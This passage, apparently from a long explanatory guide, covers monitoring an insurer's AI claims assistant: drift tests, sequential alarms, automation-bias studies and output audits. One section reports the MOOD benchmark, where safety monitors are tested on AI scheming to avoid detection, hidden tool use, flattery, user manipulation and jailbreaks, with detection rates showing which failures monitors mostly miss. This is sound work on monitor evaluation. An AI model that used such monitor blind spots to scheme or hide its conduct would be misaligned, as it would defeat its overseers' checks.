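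| Method | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on an image classifier's output probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy on compressed images | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Old-or-new classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The simplest test did best, even with the strict correction for testing many quantities. It needs the model's outputs, so it can run only after the model answers, which is fine for a monthly comparison. The old-or-new classifier did poorly with few images because it had to learn from half of them.

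These averages don't show the insurer's main difficulty. When Rabanser and colleagues removed some or all of the images of one class and left the rest alone, the best method detected the change 7% of the time with 100 images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. A change in class frequencies is hard to see in the outputs because every image still looks like an ordinary member of its class. The stability index has an advantage here if the insurer already records the type of loss, but it doesn't help with fences unless "fence" is a category or the whole storm category grows.

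### A running test on the flags

A batch test makes the insurer wait for a full batch. Testing every day instead lets false alarms accumulate, as does running many checks on each claim. Li and colleagues avoid both problems in SCOPE with a test that updates after every input, using only whether the single-input threshold flagged that input.

The insurer chooses a baseline flag rate, say 5%, and a higher rate that would be worrying, say 20%. The evidence starts at 1. After each claim, the insurer multiplies it by how much more probable the result is at 20% than at 5%:

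- a flag multiplies the evidence by 0.20 / 0.05 = 4
- a pass multiplies it by 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.842

The alarm sounds when the evidence reaches 20. Five flags in 25 claims are enough, since they give 4⁵ × 0.842²⁰, or about 33. Four flags give only 4⁴ × 0.842²¹, or about 7.

The calculation works like a series of fair bets. If the flag rate is really 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1, so someone who started with £1 would on average still have £1 after any number of claims. Choosing when to stop can't raise that average. Suppose the insurer stops as soon as the evidence reaches 20, and the chance that this ever happens is P. Those cases alone contribute at least 20P to the average, which can't exceed 1, so P is at most 1/20.

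This result, called Ville's inequality, limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the stream. The insurer can therefore check for change after every claim without pushing the chance of a false alarm above that limit.

If the flag rate rises to 20%, the alarm goes off after a little over 20 claims on average. But the evidence tends to grow only when the rate is above 11%, so a rise from 5% to 10% could go unnoticed indefinitely. With an alternative of 10% instead of 20%, the test would detect that smaller rise after roughly 150 claims. The insurer can run both versions and use the average of the two totals, whose expected value is still at most 1 when nothing has changed.

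The insurer should set the baseline slightly above its usual flag rate. Because 2% of its claims are out of range, the 5% threshold normally flags 6.7% of all claims. With a 5% baseline, the average multiplier would then be 1.05 and the guarantee would no longer hold. A slightly higher baseline also allows for an unlucky calibration set.

Another problem is that the evidence keeps shrinking during a long quiet period. After 1,000 ordinary claims, it would typically be so small that if the share of flagged claims jumped to 20%, the alarm would take almost 700 more claims to go off. Restarting every week solves this but adds a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, or two or three false alarms a year. Raising the alarm level to 100, as Li and colleagues do, reduces that to about one every two years.

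The experiments used a baseline rate of about 5% and an alternative of 30%. When banking requests replaced travel requests, the linear readout and Mahalanobis distance both raised the alarm in every stream. On the harder split between types of banking request, Mahalanobis distance raised the alarm in 76% of streams, although it had caught only 18% of the unsupported requests individually. A score that misses most individual unsupported inputs can therefore still detect a change across many inputs. The linear readout almost never raised the alarm on this split, where it had caught unsupported requests at no more than the baseline rate. In control streams with no change, false alarms occurred in at most 2% of runs.

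Those streams consisted entirely of new texts, in shuffled order. If out-of-range claims doubled from 2% to 4% of the insurer's inbox, the share of claims flagged would rise only from 6.7% to 8.4%, even if the detector caught 90% of them. Real claims arrive in clusters. A burst pipe in a block of flats may produce ten unusual letters in a morning, but the guarantee holds only if the chance of a flag stays within the baseline whatever came just before.

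The running test would also miss the fence letters, because they don't raise flags. To detect them, the insurer needs a batch test on the embeddings or the type of loss.

### Harmless and harmful change

An alarm is evidence that the inputs have changed, but the change may not matter. Suppose storm claims grow from 10% to 50% of in-range claims, and the check still flags 23% of them and 3% of the others. The false alarm rate rises from 5% to 13%, enough to set off the running test. If the assistant handles every kind of storm claim well, the only harm is a longer review queue.

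Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a similar case in lending. A credit model treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. A new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit for a marketing campaign, so every applicant gains an enquiry. The applicants are no riskier than before, but the model now rates many of them as riskier, so the change in inputs makes its predictions worse. None of the stability measures can distinguish this from the arrival of riskier customers.

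In one image test, Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. The shift tests detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy didn't drop. They also found a difference, again harmless, between the official training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers had long treated as random samples from one source. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right.

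To tell such cases from harmful ones, they took the images that the old-or-new classifier most confidently called new, labeled them correctly, and measured the model's accuracy on only those images. They needed labels for between a hundredth and a thousandth of the total sample. This is a sensible way to look for trouble quickly, but it doesn't measure the overall error rate. An error rate of 30% on the 50 strangest claims doesn't mean that the assistant gets 30% of the month's claims wrong, so the insurer also needs a random sample.

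Harm can also occur without any visible change in the inputs. If the insurer rewrites its policies to exclude fences, the letters will look the same, but the right answer will change from "pay" to "refuse". Only checking answers against the current rules will reveal this change.

Slow change can also measurably worsen a model's predictions. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation* tested models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive care. A model was trained on patients from 2008–2010 and then tested on patients from 2017–2019. The paper estimates that among 100 of the later patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than it had with patients from 2008–2010.

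### Estimating accuracy from hesitation

Labels are slow and expensive to collect, so an inexpensive estimate of accuracy would help the insurer decide where to collect them. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) derives one from a language model's uncertainty about each token it writes. The method takes the 20 most probable candidates for each token and computes their entropy, −Σ p log p, which is low when one candidate has most of the probability and high when several have similar probabilities. It summarizes each answer's entropies with statistics such as the mean, the maximum and the spread. A small model, trained on answers of known quality, uses these statistics to estimate whether the answer is right. Averaging these estimates over a category gives its estimated accuracy.

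The estimator was tested on nine language models with 3 to 20 billion parameters and ten sets of science and mathematics questions. In the main test, it was trained on one easy set and one very hard one, then estimated accuracy on the other eight. For eight of the nine models, the estimates correlated with true accuracy at 0.90 or more, with average errors of 3 to 13 percentage points. For GPT-OSS 20B, the correlation was 0.83 and the average error was 15 points. When the estimator was trained on two sets of medium difficulty instead, the correlation for GPT-OSS rose to 0.94, Qwen3 8B had the lowest at 0.84, and the errors grew for every model.

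The choice of training questions mattered far more than the choice of estimator. Across many combinations, the typical error fell from 20–27 points with one training set to 6–16 points with four. A simple cutoff on a single statistic often did better than the more flexible estimator, but it works only with right-or-wrong labels. That would suit the insurer but not someone monitoring open conversation.

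For conversation, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used real chat requests in 11 categories and had another language model grade the answers from 1 to 10. They trained the estimator on ten categories and predicted the grade for the eleventh, and repeated this for each category. It worked for four models:

| Model | Correlation with the grades |
|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.89 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.84 |
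| Gemma-3 4B | 0.79 |

For GPT-OSS 20B, the two Qwen3 models and the two Ministral models, the correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.54, and none was clearly different from zero. Even the good results are imprecise because each is based on only 11 points. For Gemma-3 4B, for example, the interval runs from 0.37 to 0.94. The grades also came from only one model.

Answer length doesn't explain the successes. The correlation between length alone and the grades was 0.13 for Phi-3.5-mini, although it was 0.75 for Llama-3.1 8B. Nobody yet knows why the method works for some models and not others. Success on science questions didn't predict success on conversation. The insurer would have to test the method on its own assistant, which it can do only if the supplier returns token probabilities.

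The estimates are much more accurate for categories than for single answers, because random errors cancel when averaged. A low estimate for storm claims would therefore justify labeling some of those claims, but it would be a poor reason to overrule any particular recommendation.

### A sepsis alert in the pandemic

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid patient arrived, the University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts from a sepsis model made by Epic, a medical records software company. Nurses were reporting alerts at levels that "felt untenable", according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

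Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later compared alerts at Michigan and 23 other hospitals in the third week before each health system's first Covid case and the third week after. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of patients fell by 35% because hospitals cancelled planned operations, but the number of alerts still rose by 43%.

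A change can be visible in the share of patients with an alert but not in the number of alerts. One week after the first case, the hospitals had 911 alerts a day, slightly fewer than the 921 of the week before. But patient numbers were falling, so the share of patients with an alert had already risen from 9% to 11%. With more than 8,000 patients a day, a test on the share could probably have detected this long before nurses complained. A single hospital would have needed more time.

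Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether the alerts were right, though the usual account is that the patients changed and the alerts became spurious. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* attributes the problem to a changed relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is plausible because many of the new patients had a fever from a virus. But with routine patients gone, those who remained were sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Pausing the alerts could still have been reasonable, because nurses have limited time to act on them and hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis.

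The model was also unreliable before the pandemic. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites an independent validation on patients from 2018 and 2019, in which the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its positive predictions were correct. The pandemic therefore made a weak model's alerts so frequent that people stopped tolerating them, rather than pushing a well-tested model outside its validated range. A monitor that checked only for change would have shown no problem until March 2020.

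### After an alarm

Someone has to have the authority to act on an alarm. For hospitals, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in the *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, recommend a committee that includes people who understand the AI system and people who understand its clinical use. It should work with the developers on a checklist and continuing monitoring. The insurer could manage with a claims supervisor and an engineer, who would take these steps:

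1. Look for a technical cause, such as a new scanner, a changed web form or a new version of the embedding network.
2. Find out which claims account for the change, from the category shares or the claims that the old-or-new classifier ranks as newest.
3. Send those claims to review until the investigation ends, as far as staff numbers allow.
4. Draw a random sample of them, have handlers decide each one without seeing the assistant's recommendation, and count the assistant's errors.

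Suppose the handlers label 150 fence claims and find 12 errors. The observed rate is 8%, and the upper bound is about 13%, well over the insurer's limit of 5%. If they had found two errors, the bound would have been 4.2%, and the insurer could have carried on and recorded the new mix as normal.

With 12 errors, the insurer has to restrict the assistant's use, so it adds a rule that sends every fence claim to a person. This is safe but seldom sustainable when the affected claims are common. Fences make up 20% of in-range claims, or 1,960 a month, and the department can do only 300 reviews. Customers will wait, or the insurer will have to hire temporary staff.

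The handlers notice that in 10 of the 12 errors the fence belonged to a neighbour. The insurer changes the assistant's instructions so that it checks who owns the fence, then tests it on 150 new fence claims. It can't reuse the first 150, because it wrote the new instructions to fix errors found in them. If the assistant now makes only two mistakes, fences pass as a cell of their own and the insurer can lift the rule. It should also rerun the tests for other cells, since an instruction about fences may affect claims for walls and gates.

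If better instructions don't help, the remaining options are to retrain or replace the model, after which the old test results no longer apply. Recent labelled cases are the most useful data for retraining. In the sepsis evaluation, a technique that added 1,500 unlabelled patients from 2017–2019 to the training data gave results similar to training only on patients up to 2016.

### Keeping untested cases out of the reference set

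Once fence claims have passed testing, the insurer can add the new ones to the reference set and recalibrate the threshold. Adding every month's claims automatically to keep up with customers, without testing, would slowly disable the check. Of the 200 out-of-range claims each month, perhaps 15 come from small shops. After one month, a new shop claim would have at least ten near neighbours in the reference set, and a score based on the tenth-nearest would rate it as familiar. The check would stop flagging shop claims while the assistant continued to get 30% of them wrong.

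The same applies to the batch tests. Suppose the share of claims over £2,000 grows by one percentage point a month, from 20% to 35%, while the share under £500 shrinks from 50% to 35%. If the insurer compares each month with the month before, the stability index stays below 0.001. If it compares each month with the validation claims instead, the index reaches 0.14 after 15 months.

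## Checking the input before or auditing the answer after

The fence letters passed the range check because they resembled letters the insurer had tested. An output audit could have caught some of the assistant's mistakes on the fence letters before anyone noticed that the mix of claims had changed. The range check works better than an audit for the bakery letter, because it stops the assistant from recommending anything.

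How much the order matters depends on when the audit happens. An audit can run before anyone reads the model's answer or a program acts on it. It can also run weeks later on a sample of paid claims, after the insurer has already sent any wrong payments.

### What checking first prevents

Suppose the insurer let the assistant pay claims directly. The assistant would send the bakery's owner £8,900, of which the household policy covers only £600, and the insurer would have to ask for the rest back. The range check prevents this, but so would an audit that caught the error while the payment was on hold. Similarly, when an agent (a model that carries out tasks by calling other programs) is about to send an email or delete a file, either check can prevent the irreversible step if the system waits for the result.

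Checking first also saves the work of generating an answer, which is one reason Li and colleagues give for rejecting unsupported requests early. At the 5% threshold, the insurer would skip 670 of 10,000 recommendations, reducing that work by less than 7%. It would save nothing if it still ran the assistant on flagged claims to learn how often the assistant errs on them. The saving is larger for an agent that might otherwise work for an hour on a request it can't handle.

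The other advantage concerns the people who review flagged cases. A wrong answer can't influence a reviewer who never sees it.

### Reviewers who have seen a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested rating for each. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

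The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

These gaps may overstate the harm because, according to Diagnostic Imaging, the experiment did not measure the radiologists' accuracy without AI. Correct suggestions probably helped them, so their unaided accuracy may lie between the two figures.

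*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes the missing comparison between reading with and without AI. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans both ways. On scans where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers chose the rating "unremarkable" 63% of the time without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers chose it 63% of the time either way. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings.

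Language models can have a similar effect. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians questions about skin diseases. Each physician answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 cases where the physician was initially right and the model was wrong, the physician abandoned the correct answer.

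The 17 cases were concentrated among physicians who thought that at least one source supported the model's wrong answer. They gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 for physicians who saw no support. The citations may not have caused this whole difference, because a physician who already found the answer persuasive may have been readier to see support for it. More generally, it is plausible that fluent writing makes automation bias worse, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly.

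Some studies report much lower rates of harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI advice led medical experts to abandon a correct judgement about a tissue sample in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), following wrong AI advice caused harm in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%.

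Both rates count every assessment, including those where the advice was right. The lung model was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 observations, so the 12 harmful cases are a tenth of those where its advice could have misled someone. An accurate model does little damage through automation bias because it rarely gives bad advice.

Whether a claims handler should see the assistant's recommendation therefore depends on the claim. Suppose a handler working alone is right on 95% of claims and makes mistakes independently of the assistant. Suppose also that handlers respond to advice as the physicians did, adopting correct advice in 64% of the cases where they were wrong and giving up a correct answer in 35% of the cases where the advice was wrong.

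- On in-range claims, where the assistant is right 98% of the time, seeing the recommendation corrects 3.2% of decisions and spoils 0.7%, so the handler's accuracy rises from 95% to about 97.5%.
- On out-of-range claims, where the assistant is right 70% of the time, it corrects 2.3% and spoils 10.1%, so accuracy falls to about 87%.

Claims handlers may not behave like physicians, but the direction of the result holds for a wide range of rates. The result supports leaving the recommendation off the review sheet when a claim is flagged and including it otherwise.

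Other remedies for automation bias are incomplete. The physicians wrote down their own answers before seeing the model's, and many still switched to a wrong one. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy even when it came with visual explanations. It also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnoses whether it gave the first or second opinion, but clinicians working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. The insurer therefore can't assume that a person who audits a good system's answers will improve them.

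A range check can itself produce automation bias if handlers treat an unflagged claim as safe. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which AI wrongly cleared some mammograms that showed cancer. The median reader's sensitivity, the share of cancers found, fell from 71% to 39%, and eye tracking showed that readers paid less attention to these images.

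### Errors that only the answer reveals

Suppose the assistant recommends refusing a claim for a stolen bicycle because the policy "excludes goods kept in a shed". A program can search the policy for that exclusion. If it isn't there, the insurer has found an unsupported refusal, even though the letter was ordinary. No check could have looked for the invented exclusion before the assistant wrote it.

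An audit can also redo a calculation, run a piece of code or compare a summary with its source. Such checks are often easier than producing the answer, and they work on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Of the assistant's 256 errors a month, 196 are on in-range claims, which a range check passes by design.

The MOOD benchmark includes failures that a check on the prompt alone must miss. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether safety monitors can catch kinds of misbehaviour that were absent from their training data. Existing safety classifiers have been trained on so many known failures that it is hard to find a new one to test them on, so Feng and colleagues trained their own classifiers on a restricted set of conversations and tested them on seven kinds of failure that they had left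 out.

In four of the seven test sets, the prompts are unusual. In the other three, the prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts, and only the responses are abnormal. A detector that reads only the prompt should do no better than chance at separating conversations in those three sets from ordinary ones.

Feng and colleagues then combined the classifier with OOD detectors that read the whole conversation, including the response. These detectors are therefore output audits, although they use the same kinds of score as a range check. The table gives the share of conversations each monitor flagged when its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations. These monitors used Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter language model.

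| Conversations | Unusual part | Classifier alone | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Prompt | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| False claims about missing or failed tools | Prompt | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | Prompt | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure computer code | Prompt | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | Response | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme flattery of the user's beliefs | Response | 49.9% | 53.8% |
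| Attempts to control the user | Response | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Harmless conversations in Swahili | Language | 0.0% | 98.4% |

Feng and colleagues report that adding Mahalanobis distance raised average recall, the share of failures flagged, from 39% to 45%, and that adding perplexity as well raised it to 46%. These averages cover seven new kinds of failure and one set of unsafe conversations resembling the training data. The classifier already caught 91% of the unsafe conversations in that set. For the seven new kinds of failure alone, average recall rose from 31% to 38% with Mahalanobis distance and to 39% with both scores.

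The gain is still worthwhile. In another family of models, the best combination built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model matched or beat a classifier about 20 times larger that had no OOD detector. But every monitor in the study caught less than 20% of the tool failures and less than 20% of the insecure code. Perplexity is averaged over all the words in a conversation, which dilutes the signal when only a few are strange, so it could miss a single sentence about a bakery.

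The combination with Mahalanobis distance wrongly flagged almost all of the 500 harmless conversations that Feng and colleagues machine-translated into Swahili. It flagged under 2% of the insecure code, so it was much more sensitive to an unfamiliar language than to a dangerous response. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data reduced the false alarms to 7.6% and left average recall at 44.8%. However, the failure sets include no harmful conversations in Swahili, which the adjusted detector may now treat as familiar.

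### Reading the prompt and the response together

Some prompts are ambiguous until the model responds. A question about how to "kill a child" might concern violence or a computer process. *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) uses this example to argue for a detector that reads both the prompt and the response.

PROOD begins with a label for the kind of prompt to detect, such as "harmful or illegal". A language model writes 200 prompts that match the label and 200 that don't, and answers them all. PROOD embeds each prompt and its response, joins the two embeddings, and fits one bell-shaped distribution to the pairs whose prompts match the label and another to the rest. For a new pair, it computes the likelihood ratio between the two distributions. It can do this after every token and stop once the ratio is decisive. In the experiments, it read at most 20 tokens of the response, so a system could withhold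 the answer before a user saw any of it.

Tint compared PROOD with COOD, a detector that Tint had adapted to read prompts alone. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests with junk text added to hide their meaning, F1 rose from 0.871 with COOD to 0.934 with PROOD, and AUROC from 0.821 to 0.979. F1 combines precision and detection rate, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

The response accounts for only part of this gain, because PROOD also uses a different scoring formula. In a comparison of ways to classify prompt–response pairs, Tint applied COOD's formula and got an F1 of 0.922 on AdvBench, which suggests that most of the improvement over 0.871 came from the response. On a set of questions that need unavailable tools, such as today's weather, only about a third of the gain appears to come from the response (0.943 to 0.958, with the full method at 0.987).

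The AdvBench test may overstate PROOD's performance for two reasons. The harmless prompts came from a separate collection, so differences in style could have helped PROOD tell them apart from the harmful ones. The language model may also have refused many of the harmful requests, and a refusal is easy to recognize. If so, some of PROOD's successes were on conversations where the model had already avoided the harm.

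### Predicting an error before the answer exists

A system could also try to predict, before answering, whether its answer will be wrong. If this worked on ordinary inputs, audits would lose much of their advantage.

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on six language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's hidden state at the last token of a question, then let the model answer and marked the answer right or wrong. They averaged the hidden states for each group and drew a line through the two averages. They score a new question by the position of its hidden state along that line, so the model doesn't need to generate any text.

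They trained this probe on trivia questions and tested it on other kinds of questions. For comparison, they trained a classifier on a separate network's embeddings of the same questions. Each range below covers the six models.

| Test questions | AUROC of the probe | AUROC of the embedding classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
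| A person's year of birth | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| School mathematics problems in words | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The embedding classifier did slightly better than the probe on trivia for most models, but it usually transferred worse. It may have learned which topics the model often gets wrong, while the probe picked up something closer to the model's own confidence. When a model answered "I don't know", its hidden state tended to lie at the low end of the line.

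Probes trained on trivia failed to transfer to school mathematics for every model. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of question performed reasonably well on every dataset, so the hidden state seems to contain information about errors in mathematics too. But the boundary that separates right from wrong answers on trivia doesn't separate them on multi-step arithmetic. A probe trained on burst-pipe claims could likewise be useless for theft claims.

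The insurer's 2,000 labelled claims may be too few to train the probe, which needs examples of both correct and wrong answers. At an error rate of 2%, only about 40 of the claims would be examples of mistakes. The probe reached good accuracy with as few as 160 trivia questions, but Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose questions that the models often got wrong.

They compared the probe only with methods that don't use the answer, so the results can't show how much an audit would add. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, come closer by applying one detector to the same task at several stages. Their agents call tools such as a flight-booking program, and sometimes invent details the user never gave, such as a date when the user asks only for a flight to Sydney.

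The Latent Critic is a detector added to the agent's language model as a small component. It uses the model's internal state to classify a call as sound or identify which detail is invented. For calls with an invented detail, the average probability it gave that something was ungrounded was 19.5% before the agent began the call, 16.3% after the agent had chosen the tool, and 95.2% once the agent had written the name of the field it was about to fill with the invented value.

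On this evidence, the useful warning comes too late for an input range check but early enough to block the call. Part of the jump may reflect training, because the detector was trained only on completed calls. In this example, a simpler program that lists the facts needed for a booking could give an earlier warning, because it would detect the missing date before the agent wrote anything.

Reading the attempted call also lets the system identify for the agent which detail it invented. With this feedback, the share of executed details that were correct rose from 49.7% to 69.8%, and the agent supplied about as many of the required details as before. It supplied fewer of them when the system reported only that it had blocked the call. A range check can't offer such a correction because it runs before there is an answer to correct.

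Detectors that read the answer also sometimes fail to transfer to new kinds of task. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh compared the Latent Critic with a language model that judged the text of each finished call, and with a linear probe on the agent's hidden states. Each cell below gives the AUROC on familiar kinds of task, then the AUROC on new ones.

| Detector | Agent built on Qwen3-4B | Agent built on Llama-xLAM-2-8B |
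|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.782, 0.616 | 0.833, 0.514 |
| Language model as judge | 0.915, 0.884 | 0.903, 0.630 |
| Latent Critic | 0.966, 0.925 | 0.926, 0.649 |

The two stronger detectors held up well on new tasks with the first agent, but neither did much better than chance with the second. The scores Kotte tested, some of which need the finished answer, had a similar problem on new datasets. Adjusting the threshold after each answer did not restore the error limit on those datasets at any of seven adjustment speeds, though it helped when the data changed gradually.

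### Which errors each check can prevent

A perfect range check would send every out-of-range claim to review and no others. If reviewers corrected every error they saw, the check would prevent 200 × 30% = 60 of the assistant's 256 errors a month, or 23%. If the insurer bought a rival that sells many business policies, and 2,000 of the 10,000 claims were then out of range, the assistant would make 600 errors on those claims and 160 on the other 8,000. The same check would then prevent 600 of the 760 errors, or 79%.

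In general, if π is the share of claims out of range, and e_out and e_in are the error rates outside and inside the range, a perfect range check prevents this share of errors:

π·e_out / [π·e_out + (1 − π)·e_in]

With error rates of 30% out of range and 2% in range, a perfect range check would prevent half of all errors when π is 6.25%, or 625 claims a month. This share also rises as the assistant improves on ordinary claims. If the in-range error rate fell to 0.5%, the assistant would make only 49 errors on in-range claims, and the check would prevent 55% of all errors even with 200 out-of-range claims.

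An audit's share depends on how many errors it can recognize. Suppose the insurer's audit catches 60% of errors on in-range claims but only 30% on the others, because the insurer designed it around household policies. The range check uses the 5% threshold and catches 90% of out-of-range claims. If the two checks miss errors independently, the monthly figures are:

| | 200 claims out of range | 2,000 claims out of range |
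|---|---|---|
| All errors without checks | 256 | 760 |
| Prevented by the range check alone | 64 (25%) | 548 (72%) |
| Prevented by the audit alone | 136 (53%) | 276 (36%) |
| Prevented by both together | 177 (69%) | 657 (86%) |

In the first column, the real range check prevents slightly more errors than the perfect one, because its false alarms happen to send about 10 in-range errors to review. The audit prevents more errors than the range check when out-of-range claims are rare, but fewer when they are common. Using both prevents the most errors in either case.

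The results in the second column would be hard to achieve because the range check would flag 2,200 claims a month and the department can review only 300. The insurer would have to hire reviewers, send business claims straight to the commercial department, or test the assistant on them and extend its validated range.

### Dividing the work

Input range checks are most valuable when out-of-range inputs are common, when the model does much worse on them, or when nobody can quickly verify an answer. A doctor may not learn for years whether an AI system was right that a scan showed no disease, so it is better to reject an out-of-range scan before the system analyzes it.

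Audits are most valuable when a program can test the answer exactly and with little computation, as with computer code that has a good set of tests. They also suit services whose inputs vary so much that a range check would flag many harmless ones. For example, a general assistant would be much less useful if it rejected every unfamiliar language.

The insurer should run the range check first and send flagged claims to handlers without a recommendation. The assistant then makes recommendations on the unflagged claims, and the audit checks each one before anyone acts on it.

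Audits also take up reviewers' time. The 1% range threshold already uses 218 of the department's 300 reviews. If the audit wrongly flagged 3% of the assistant's correct recommendations, it would add nearly 300 more. The insurer should therefore begin with exact tests, such as whether a quoted exclusion appears in the policy, because they seldom raise false alarms. When a recommendation fails one, the system can send the error back to the assistant and let it try once more before a person takes over.

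### When the checks disagree

If the insurer also runs the assistant and the audit on flagged claims, the audit will sometimes find nothing wrong. That is the right result for the beehive letter, because the recommendation to pay was correct.

Relying on the audit could easily be a mistake with the bakery letter. The assistant recommends payment because the policy covers water damage from burst pipes. The audit finds that clause in the policy, confirms that the total is below the contents limit, and passes the recommendation. It doesn't check whether the ovens belonged to a business, because nobody designing an audit for household claims thought to include that test.

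An audit therefore has its own validated range, so passing it should not cancel a warning that the input was outside the model's range. The exception is an audit that tests everything that matters. For example, if a program can verify every step of a mathematical proof, it makes no difference how unusual the question was.

The opposite disagreement arises when an ordinary-looking claim passes the range check but its recommendation fails the audit, as with the claim for the pipe that burst two days after the policy lapsed. The system should then hold the recommendation until a handler decides whether the assistant or the audit was wrong.

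If the assistant was wrong, the insurer should record which cell of the coverage table the claim belongs to. It shouldn't add the error to the original test results, because that would count new failures without counting new successes. But several audit failures of the same kind are a good reason to draw a random sample of recent claims from that cell and measure the error rate again. Ten such failures in a month among the fence letters could have prompted the insurer to do this even without an alarm from a drift test.
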